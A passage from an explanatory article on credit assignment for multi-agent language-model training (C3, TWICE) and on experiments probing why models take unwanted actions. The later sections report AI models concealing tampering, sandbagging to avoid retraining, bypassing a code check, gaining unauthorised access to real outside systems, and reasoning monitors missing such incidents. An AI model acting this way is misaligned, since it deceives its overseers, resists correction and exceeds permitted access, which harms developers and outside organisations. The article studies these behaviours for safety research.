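Chen and colleagues then trained the two-agent team with three methods of assigning credit, each allowed eight complete runs per problem. MAPPO uses a critic. MAGRPO, a version of GRPO for teams, gives every message in a run the same score. C3's eight runs came from having the Actor write four solutions for each of two plans.

This is a noisier version of C3 than the one in the ranking test, because each plan is compared with only one other plan. If σ² is 0.25, the standard error of a plan's credit is 0.35. The Actor's credits don't have this noise, because nothing random happens after it writes the solution.

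With messages limited to 512 tokens, C3 scored 82.8% on MATH500, a set of competition-style maths problems, compared with 74.5% for MAGRPO and 69.3% for MAPPO. Its 8.3-point lead over MAGRPO held across five training runs. On two easier benchmarks, all three methods scored above 92%, and C3 had no significant advantage over MAGRPO.

The gap was much smaller with a limit of 2,048 tokens. On MATH500, C3 scored 89.5%, MAPPO 88.9% and the untrained team 88.5%. The untrained team did better with the longer limit than any trained team did with the shorter one, so part of the 8-point lead may come from learning to finish within 512 tokens. Across four benchmarks, C3 averaged 65.3%, MAPPO 64.2% and the untrained team 63.0%. MAGRPO scored 89.0% on MATH500 partway through training but later collapsed to 1.9%. The researchers trained only one model per method in this setting, so we don't know how much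 the results would vary between training runs.

C3 used 120 million tokens in the longer setting, 37% fewer than MAPPO. With three agents, it used 32% fewer. C3 saves tokens by reusing the start of each run. For example, two plans and eight solutions take 10 messages, while eight separate runs of the team take 16.

This saving depends on sharing continuations between steps. If we instead credited every step of a ten-agent chain separately, with four alternatives per step and four continuations of each alternative, the agents would have to write 760 extra messages per problem, compared with 80 for eight ordinary runs. A fixed number of runs can also cover only so many steps, because C3 needs at least two alternatives at a step to make a comparison.

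### Reusing the luck

Much of the noise in continuations comes from luck unrelated to the step in question. *Same Luck, Different Choice* (Surio, Engel and colleagues, 2026) presents TWICE, a method that tries to cancel this noise by giving the original run and the alternative run the same luck. The paper is an October 2026 preprint, and the results below come from its own experiments.

They train agents to answer questions by searching a fixed copy of Wikipedia. The search tool and the grader always give the same output for the same input, so the only randomness is in how the language model picks each token. Because TWICE picks tokens with the Gumbel-max method, it doesn't have to assume that randomness in the world works that way.

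After an ordinary run with reward U, TWICE goes back to one turn, such as a search query, and has the agent write an alternative using fresh noise. The agent then continues from the alternative, reusing the original run's noise in all later turns. The turn's credit is U − U′, where U′ is the second run's reward.

The noise has to stay aligned even when the alternative is longer or shorter. TWICE labels each random draw by its turn, line and position in the line, so a longer query doesn't change the noise for the next turn. A single stream of random numbers would lose this alignment, as in the simulated football match.

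Sharing noise doesn't bias the credit, because each of the two runs is still an ordinary sample of the agent's behaviour. It only makes their outcomes vary together, which reduces the variance of the difference:

Var(U − U′) = (1 − ρ) × Var(U − U′ with independent noise)

where ρ measures how strongly the two outcomes are correlated. It averaged 0.57 in the main experiments, which means that the variance fell by more than half.

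Suppose the agent succeeds 55% of the time after its original query and 45% of the time after the alternative. The table shows what a single comparison of the two queries would produce.

| Noise in later turns | Right sign | Tie | Wrong sign | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 30% | 50% | 20% | 0.50 |
| Shared, ρ = 0.57 | 16% | 78% | 6% | 0.21 |
| Shared as well as possible | 10% | 90% | 0% | 0.09 |

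Sharing noise produces more ties, so both the wrong sign and the right sign become rarer, the wrong sign much more so. If we broke ties with a coin toss, the sign would be right 55% of the time in all three rows. Shared noise helps when we combine many comparisons, because the few that don't tie mostly agree. In a small simulated task where Surio and colleagues could calculate the true credits, both methods got the sign right a little over half the time from one comparison. With 16 comparisons, shared noise was right 89% of the time and independent noise 76%.

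The advantage of shared noise grows as effects get smaller. With independent noise, detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many comparisons. With shared noise, it can take only about twice as many, as long as comparisons that point the wrong way remain rare.

### Testing TWICE

To check credits from real training, Surio and colleagues estimated the true credit of 1,036 decisions by a 3-billion-parameter model, using 128 further runs for each. They counted how often each method gave credit the wrong sign among the 612 decisions whose estimated credit was at least 0.05 in either direction.

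| Method | Wrong sign |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 31.8% |
| CRR, one rerun with independent noise | 21.7% |
| VinePPO, several reruns before and after each turn | 18.6% |
| TWICE | 6.9% |

Ties account for much of the large fall from 21.7% to 6.9%. In the comparisons used for training, TWICE tied 71% of the time and had the right sign 22% of the time, while CRR tied 48% of the time and had the right sign 30% of the time. A tie is still better for training than a wrong sign, since it doesn't push the agent in the wrong direction. TWICE's credits also had a correlation of 0.72 with the estimated true credits, compared with 0.51 for VinePPO, and ties do lower this correlation when the true credit is large.

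For a decision where the agent succeeds about half the time, the reference has a standard error of about 0.09, larger than the 0.05 cut-off. Some of the "true" signs are probably wrong, although every method faced the same problem.

TWICE also produced better agents. The table shows each method's average accuracy on seven question-answering benchmarks and the number of tokens it generated relative to GRPO.

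| Method | 3-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.4% | 42.0% | 1.0× |
| GRPO with twice as many runs | 38.1% | 42.7% | 2.0× |
| CRR | 40.3% | 44.3% | 1.7× |
| VinePPO | 40.8% | 44.8% | 3.2× |
| AT²PO, which compares branches of a tree of runs | 41.0% | 44.8% | 1.0× |
| TWICE | 42.7% | 46.5% | 1.7× |

Extra computation alone can't explain TWICE's improvement over GRPO, because doubling GRPO's runs added only 0.7 points. But AT²PO gets within 1.7 points of TWICE without extra tokens. When Surio and colleagues cut TWICE's extra tokens from 70% to 20% of GRPO's total, TWICE's score on the smaller model fell to 40.9%, about the same as AT²PO's.

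The best evidence for shared noise comes from experiments that changed little else. Replacing shared noise with independent noise in TWICE lowered the smaller model's score by 1.5 points and raised the percentage of wrong signs to 20.4%. Adding shared noise to Tree-GRPO, another method that compares branches, raised its score from 40.5% to 41.8% without extra compute.

TWICE saves compute by testing only some turns. For each turn, it predicts how likely the two runs are to have different outcomes, divides this by the compute the rerun would take, and tests the turn with a probability proportional to the square root of the result. To avoid bias, it divides each credit by the probability that the turn was tested, so a turn with a one-in-four chance of a test has its credit multiplied by four. Choosing turns at random instead lowered the score by 0.8 points.

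TWICE adds GRPO's equal credit to its own to form the final training signal. Removing GRPO's part lowered the score by a point, probably because turns without a rerun then had no signal.

### Where these methods fit

*From Reasoning to Agentic* covers 69 papers up to the end of July 2026, so it predates TWICE. Of its 56 core methods, 21 are for reasoning, 31 are for agents or a mixture of the two, and only 4 are for teams. It treats the outputs of critics and language-model judges as proxies unless someone has checked them against continuations or interventions.

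More generally, according to the survey, reruns measure a causal effect when they start from the same restored state and use the same rules for everything that follows. Sharing random numbers across reruns can change the variance of the estimate but not the average being estimated. C3 and TWICE both meet these conditions and differ mainly in whether they redraw the later randomness or reuse it.

If we have only the text of past runs, we may not be able to tell whether an action helps. Suppose a booking site is in one of two modes, each half the time, and an agent knows the mode from a memory that the log doesn't include. The agent uses tool A in the first mode and tool B in the second, and always succeeds. If A works in both modes and B works only in the second, always using A would succeed 50 percentage points more often than always using B. If B works in both and A works only in the first,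 the difference is reversed. The logs are identical in the two cases, but we could distinguish them by restoring the site and the memory and trying the other tool.

Few methods assigned credit to individual messages when C3 appeared. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) covers 84 papers, systems and benchmarks up to May 2026, and C3 was the only one that explicitly estimated a message's counterfactual credit. Zhang selected the 84 by hand, so there may have been others.

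### Larger models and less predictable tools

Chen and colleagues trained only 4-billion-parameter models, in teams of two or three, on maths problems with checkable answers. Surio and colleagues trained models of up to 14 billion parameters, with up to eight searches per question. Their method's lead over AT²PO shrank from 2.2 points with the smallest model to 1.4 with the largest. Neither paper tests a frontier model or a run with dozens of tool calls. By comparison, the developer of Kimi K2.6, a commercial system, reports up to 300 agents and 4,000 coordinated steps, according to Zhang.

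Tools are a bigger uncertainty. When Surio and colleagues made the search results partly random, the correlation between paired runs fell from 0.57 to 0.36, but TWICE still beat CRR by 1.7 points. Random results only add noise, because each run still draws them from the same distribution. But if a tool has hidden state, the original run can change the results the alternatives get. For example, if the original run books the last hotel room, every alternative will fail, and both methods will wrongly credit the original query with the difference. Neither paper tests tools with hidden state.

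### Useful credit and faithful credit

An agent's improvement in training is weak evidence that the credits correctly explain its runs. GRPO also improves agents, although it gave almost a third of the tested decisions credit with the wrong sign. The deletion test and C3 can give the same plan credits of opposite sign, yet on average they push the Reasoner in the same direction. Comparing credits with fresh continuations tests faithfulness better, because it checks whether the credits predict the effect of changing a message.

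Even accurate credits may not identify the cause of a particular failure. TWICE keeps the random draws of the original run, but, as with the simulated penalty, the result for that run depends on how the program assigns them. Whether another query would have rescued a failed run can depend on whether the draws are labelled by line or taken from a single stream, even though the average credit is the same.

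Both methods also assign no blame to a mistake that the agent always makes, because they redraw the step from the same policy. Zero blame is reasonable for training because the agent has produced nothing better to learn from. Such cases may become more common as training makes agents more consistent. In Surio and colleagues' experiments, the share of alternatives identical to the original rose from 5.2% to 29.4%.

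## Why did a language model take an unwanted action?

Rerunning an agent can help locate the step that caused harm, but its developers also need to know why it took that step. Suppose an agent that maintains a company's servers deletes the files that record its own activity. It may have mistaken them for temporary files, or misread an instruction to remove everything that customers don't need. Or it may have deleted them because they let people check what it was doing.

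If the agent mixed up the files, requiring a person's approval for deletions is probably enough. If it misread the instruction, the developers should rewrite the instruction. But an agent that was trying to avoid being watched might look for a way around the approval step, so it would need stronger and more expensive controls. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post about such investigations, calls a harmful action a mistake if the system didn't realise it was causing harm, and misalignment if the system knowingly violated the user's intent.

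Words like "intent" and "motive" may suggest that a language model has coherent, human-like motives. The post warns that it may have none, and uses "motivation" for any simple factor that helps explain a model's behaviour across many situations.

The post also lists ten cases in which alarming behaviour had a more innocent explanation. In one, Claude Opus 4.5 made up search results after testers fed it fake defamatory articles about its developer. This looked like deception, but the model had apparently mistaken the articles for an attempt to hijack it, and it had been trained to ignore such attempts. These cases show that behaviour alone doesn't establish motive, though ten chosen examples can't show how often alarming behaviour is innocent. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, similarly argue that many studies of human-like misalignment need stronger evidence before anyone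 bases critical safety decisions on them.

### Reading the reasoning, then changing the situation

To investigate a model's motives, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues (2026) first read its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it acts, and list possible motives. They then edit the prompt or the files to remove one possible motive at a time, rerun the model many times, and count how often it still takes the same action. Like a saliency map, the chain of thought can suggest a hypothesis but can't confirm it.

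In one test environment, the language model Kimi K2.5 had to improve an email asking investors for money. Among the company's documents, it found a legal review showing that the main client used the product for mass surveillance of an ethnic minority in Myanmar. Kimi added a warning to the email in 65% of runs. Its reasoning mentioned human rights, the law, harm to investors and the lack of human supervision, so the researchers edited each of these.

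| Edit | Runs in which Kimi warned the recipient |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Replace the surveillance with something harmless | 0% |
| Remove the ethical problem (the product tracks vehicles, not people) | 35% |
| Remove the sentence about an automated workflow | 51% |
| Say that investors face no risk | 54% |
| Say that the company's operations are lawful | 56% |
| Combine several edits | about 3% |

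The ethical problem had the largest effect of any motive, but no single motive explains the behaviour. Some influences became clear only after others were removed. Moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden lowered the rate from 65% to 59%, which could be chance. Once the researchers had removed most of the other reasons for a warning, the same move lowered it from 19% to 3%. Similarly, if a car brakes for either a pedestrian or a warning light and both are present, removing one doesn't stop it from braking.

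Kimi's explanations poorly reflected the size of these effects. When it had to justify its changes to the email, its justifications mentioned investor protection in 100% of the runs with a warning, legal compliance in 97% and ethics in 84%, although removing the ethical problem had the largest effect. Its explanations also depended on how the researchers asked, since human rights came first when they made it rank its motives instead.

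Singh and colleagues also changed the recipient. Kimi gave a warning in 88% of emails to the company's board, 29% of those to a reporter and 11% of those to landlords. The researchers conclude that Kimi was protecting people with money at stake. This is plausible, but changing the recipient also changes what belongs in the email. Companies ordinarily tell their boards about legal problems, but it would be strange to discuss clients in a letter to a landlord.

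In another environment, DeepSeek R1 takes a maths test and then has to report whether it noticed anything suspicious. During the test it finds a note, supposedly from an earlier instance of itself. The note says that the earlier instance replaced the real questions with easy ones to keep the model from being used in autonomous weapons, and that it reported nothing suspicious. R1 also reported nothing suspicious in 46.9% of runs. When the note instead gave fun as the reason for the tampering, R1 concealed it in only 1 of 86 runs, which shows that it understood the question.

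R1's reasoning often appealed to its identity, with lines such as "we must be consistent with the previous instance's actions". The researchers therefore changed the culprit to a whistleblowing developer, and R1's rate of concealment fell to 7.4%. The rates for other models fell by at most half. R1 expressed doubts about the note at similar rates in both versions (12.2% and 16.6% of runs), so it probably wasn't just trusting its own word more.

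They also intervened on R1's reasoning. Whenever R1 wrote a sentence about the earlier instance, they resampled that sentence until R1 wrote something else. Concealment fell from 46.9% to 33.0%, which is good evidence that these sentences influenced the outcome. But changing the culprit reduced concealment much more, so the culprit's identity may also have influenced R1 in ways that those sentences didn't express.

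R1's exact motive is less certain. Removing the note's line "I hope you understand why I did this" also greatly reduced concealment, so R1 may have been responding partly to an appeal for sympathy. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from their evidence exactly what "self-consistency" means here.

### Was o3 confused?

The same researchers studied *sandbagging*, deliberately doing badly on a test. The model had to answer arithmetic questions and found a document saying that if it scored above 50%, its developers would train it to forget arithmetic instead of deploying it. DeepSeek R1 sandbagged in 60.5% of runs and OpenAI's o3 in 31.6%.

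The models could have been sandbagging to avoid the consequences, but R1's reasoning was full of questions such as "We are to avoid being too good at arithmetic?", which suggest it took the document as an instruction to do badly. Singh and colleagues tried to clarify what the user wanted without telling the model to do its best. One set of edits removed the sentence "We want to see if you can be deployed" from the prompt, made the document longer, and marked the threshold as a note for developers only. A separate edit moved the threshold to a list of changes, with a comment that it still applied but models weren't supposed to see it. With the clarifications, sandbagging fell to 4.2% for R1 and 0% for o3.

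The post concluded that unclear instructions fully explained both models' behaviour. In the discussion that followed, a researcher who had worked on an earlier study of o3 objected. He argued that some combination of edits can make almost any misbehaviour disappear, so its disappearance is weak evidence of the motive. He wrote that if developers caught a model sandbagging in real use, edits like these would not reassure him at all.

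The objection is strongest against investigators who keep trying edits until one works. Here, the researchers instead developed the edits on R1 and applied them to o3 unchanged. The more serious problem is that the edits changed more than the clarity of the instructions. The deleted sentence may have confused o3, but it also reminded o3 that deployment was at stake. A note for developers only could work as an order to ignore the threshold. The comment in the list of changes made the developers' wishes clear, but it also revealed that they were worried about models reacting to the threshold. A model trying to get deployed might then have stopped because it expected to be caught.

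Suppose the edits would stop 90% of confused models and 60% of models that were trying to get deployed. Seeing the behaviour stop would then multiply the odds of confusion by 1.5, so a 50% probability of confusion would become 60%. The fall from 31.6% to 0% is evidence of confusion, but much weaker evidence than it seems.

The critic had better evidence for his own view, from tests that changed the consequence of a high score. If o3 had mistaken the threshold for an instruction, it should also have underperformed when a high score meant losing points or updating a spreadsheet. It didn't do so significantly. The authors replied that only a threat to deployment conflicted with the prompt's sentence about deployment, so only that threat would cause confusion. The critic then gave results from prompts without that sentence, in which threats to deployment or to o3's knowledge still lowered its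 accuracy, by 4 to 14 percentage points in the examples he gave. One author accepted that this answered the objection.

Changing the consequence doesn't isolate a single motive either. o3 may have assumed that its users would not want to lose a useful model, and underperformed to help them. This is less likely because accuracy also fell with a prompt that the critic's data labelled as asking for the maximum score. In the end, the critic claimed only that the consequences explain some of o3's sandbagging, and the authors said they regretted their conclusion about o3, whose full reasoning they couldn't read. The evidence favours a mixture of motives for o3. For R1, the explanation based on confusion is better supported, because the written reasoning and the edits agree.

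### A motive that comes in degrees

A prediction about how much a behaviour will change is harder to get right by chance than a prediction that it will stop. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a test of this kind on Kimi K2 Thinking. The model had to add an automatic check to a code library and save its work, but existing errors in the library made the check fail. In 13% of runs, the model broke its instructions by bypassing the check instead of fixing the errors. Its reasoning included complaints that fixing them would be a lot of work.

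If Kimi was avoiding effort, it should take the shortcut less often when there are fewer errors to fix, and the rate did fall smoothly as the researchers removed errors. Removing errors also makes fixing the rest look more like part of a small task, so the drop could also mean that Kimi honestly thought the errors were outside its task. In that case, it should sometimes have said so when asked what another agent ought to do, but it never did.

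It is less clear whether Kimi knew that its user would object. The researchers let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. A model with something to hide should have chosen a narrower review after taking the shortcut, but Kimi didn't. According to the post, Kimi might have recognised the test or misunderstood the choice. *Model Incrimination*, the paper behind the post, therefore treats the result as an absence of evidence for misalignment and doesn't claim to have ruled it out.

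### "It's only a simulation"

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, applied similar methods to real incidents in 2026. In four cases, its models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

In its first report, in July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had regularly written that they were in a simulation. In a later assessment, it withdrew this interpretation and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed.

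The company was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which kept writing that its surroundings were simulated despite strong signs that they were real. When researchers showed the same signs one at a time to separate copies of the model, the copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly judged only about 1% of them that way. That gap overstates the bias because, unlike the original, the copies were asked directly and weren't told that there was no internet access. But Mythos 5 also became less willing to acknowledge possible harm after it had committed to its plan, even as evidence that the systems were real kept growing.

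To test whether the model's stated belief explained its behaviour, the researchers went back to just before Mythos 5 committed to a harmful plan, edited the preceding output, and let the model continue. With more realistic evidence, it wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but it acted harmfully in about 45% of runs either way. Adding evidence for or against a simulation earlier in the transcript also made no significant difference to its actions.

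Mythos 5 did abandon its original route in every run where the edited output stated outright that the target was on the public internet and was not a replica. In 22% of those runs, however, it looked for a simulated way to carry out the same plan.

These results count against the explanation that Mythos 5 acted only because it was convinced that nothing was real, but they don't show that its belief had no influence. A model that goes ahead unless it is certain of doing harm would ignore a rise in the probability of harm from 10% to 70% and still stop at 100%. Testing only the lower range would miss this, just as moving a reward within the southern part of a room missed the weakness of the agent that had trained there. A model like that is reckless, which is also how Anthropic describes Mythos 5.

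Claude Opus 4.7 did something similar for a different reason. It recognised that it was attacking a real company's system, but assumed the company was part of the exercise. The table shows how often it continued the attack after each edit.

| Edit to the transcript | Runs in which Opus 4.7 engaged the real system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| Add evidence that the company is real | 67% |
| Add a notice that access is not permitted | 23% |
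| Add a message from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

In nearly all of the remaining 23%, it only read pages or data. Clear rules about which systems are off limits should therefore help a lot with Opus 4.7. Mythos 5 also responded to a reminder of the rules, but not for long. It stopped in 90% of runs when the reminder came immediately before its next action, and in only 40% when the reminder was three turns earlier.

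The third model in the assessment, an internal research model, stopped its attack after recognising the name of a real company. When the researchers reran it from that moment, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. It never stopped when they replaced the name with a fictitious one, so the real name did matter, but it was rarely enough to make the model stop. Someone who had only the original transcript might wrongly conclude that this model stops once it knows its target is real.

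All these reruns start partway through a transcript in which the model had already done questionable things, so some of the later misbehaviour may continue that pattern. Another Claude model had to imitate the outside systems' responses. Anthropic is also assessing its own products, although it has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models.

The assessment still gives strong reasons not to treat written reasoning as a record of causes. Mythos 5 was about twice as likely to acknowledge possible harm when the researchers described their question as private (27% versus 13%). A monitor that reads models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the talk of a simulation led it to conclude that nobody was at risk. Records of what a model did may also be unreliable. In a separate incident, METR and Redwood Research found falsified records, which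 limits any explanation drawn from logs.

### Testing explanations by prediction

Each of these investigations took experts a lot of work and covered only a few cases. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) automates such investigations and uses them to test explanations. Its measure of an explanation is *counterfactual simulatability*, which is how well the explanation helps someone predict what the model would do if the input were different. This is close to what "faithful" means here.

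Their system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), works in four steps:

1. It runs a language model on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collects 30 responses to each.
2. Another model reads the responses and picks out unexpected behaviour.
3. An investigating agent proposes causes and tests them with 5 to 15 edits to the prompt, collecting new responses each time.
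4. A separate judge scores how well the experiments support the resulting explanation.

For example, the model Gemma 3 had to explain code containing the function randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, it said that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the function returns numbers from 2 to 11. When the investigator renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", leaving the calculation unchanged, the mistake appeared in 1 of 30 responses. Gemma had apparently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

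Karvonen and colleagues use only the measured results, because many of the written explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong. Each test item is a claim that a particular edit changes the frequency of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They count the claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and leave out everything in between. With 30 responses before and after the edit, the standard error of the change is at most 13 points, so chance alone is unlikely to produce a change of 50 points. The false claims are also reasonable guesses, since the investigator thought them worth testing.

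The researchers then asked whether tools that read a model's internal activations help to predict these results. Claude Opus 4.8 read each transcript and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In the comparison conditions, it could also consult one of three tools up to five times:

- An activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
- A natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in words.
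- A sparse autoencoder, with a short description of each active feature.

None of the tools led to better predictions than reading the transcript alone. This was true for both models under study, Gemma 3 and the smaller Qwen3-8B, and when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions instead. The tools sometimes helped. For the randomNum mistake, for example, the natural-language autoencoder's output described Gemma as probably thinking of a number between "min" and "max". But other outputs missed the cause or pointed to a wrong one, which cancelled out the benefit.

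One reason may be that the tools described the edited feature and the behaviour without connecting them. Among claims where the edit changed the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly linked the two as cause and effect in only 0.6% of cases. The predictor had to guess the connection from concepts that appeared near each other, which is again correlational attribution.

Nobody knows the best score a predictor could achieve on this test without running the edit, so there may have been little room for improvement. The researchers also excluded tools that change activations, because using one would come close to running the experiment. Most of the behaviours were simple, and the dataset kept only those with a cause that a clean edit could isolate. A tool might do better at detecting hidden beliefs, which Anthropic used natural-language autoencoders to look for in Mythos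 5. Their output suggested that the model sometimes represented its surroundings as real while writing that they were simulated, but Anthropic called this evidence inconclusive.

Even a claim about belief often implies a counterfactual. In a summary of their work, Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a report that a model believed its bypass of a permission system was legitimate. The report is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the system without that belief. They recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as suggestive until someone tests them with an intervention.

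### Teaching a model to predict its own changes

Karvonen and colleagues also used the experiments as training data. They showed a model one of its own transcripts, described an edit, and trained it to predict whether the edit would have changed its behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, which had also carried out the investigations of itself.

Both models became substantially better at predicting the effects of edits they hadn't seen in training, including edits to transcripts from a different source. They also improved on a task that the training didn't cover, in which a prompt contains a hint, such as a professor's opinion, and the model has to say whether its answer would change without the hint. On the new investigations, their probability of rating a true claim above a false one was within 0.03 of Opus 4.8's in either direction.

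The researchers found no evidence that this was introspection. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on data about themselves and on data about each other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as that model predicted its own. Any private knowledge a model had of its own workings should have given it an advantage when predicting itself. The models seem to have learned what an outside observer could also learn from the same experiments.

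Training the models to explain their behaviour in their own words was less successful. The larger model's accuracy at recognising when a hint had influenced it rose from 59% to 68%, but the smaller model didn't improve. The researchers also gave the explanations to other models and asked them to predict the effects of edits. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations' confident, specific claims about what would have happened were often wrong.
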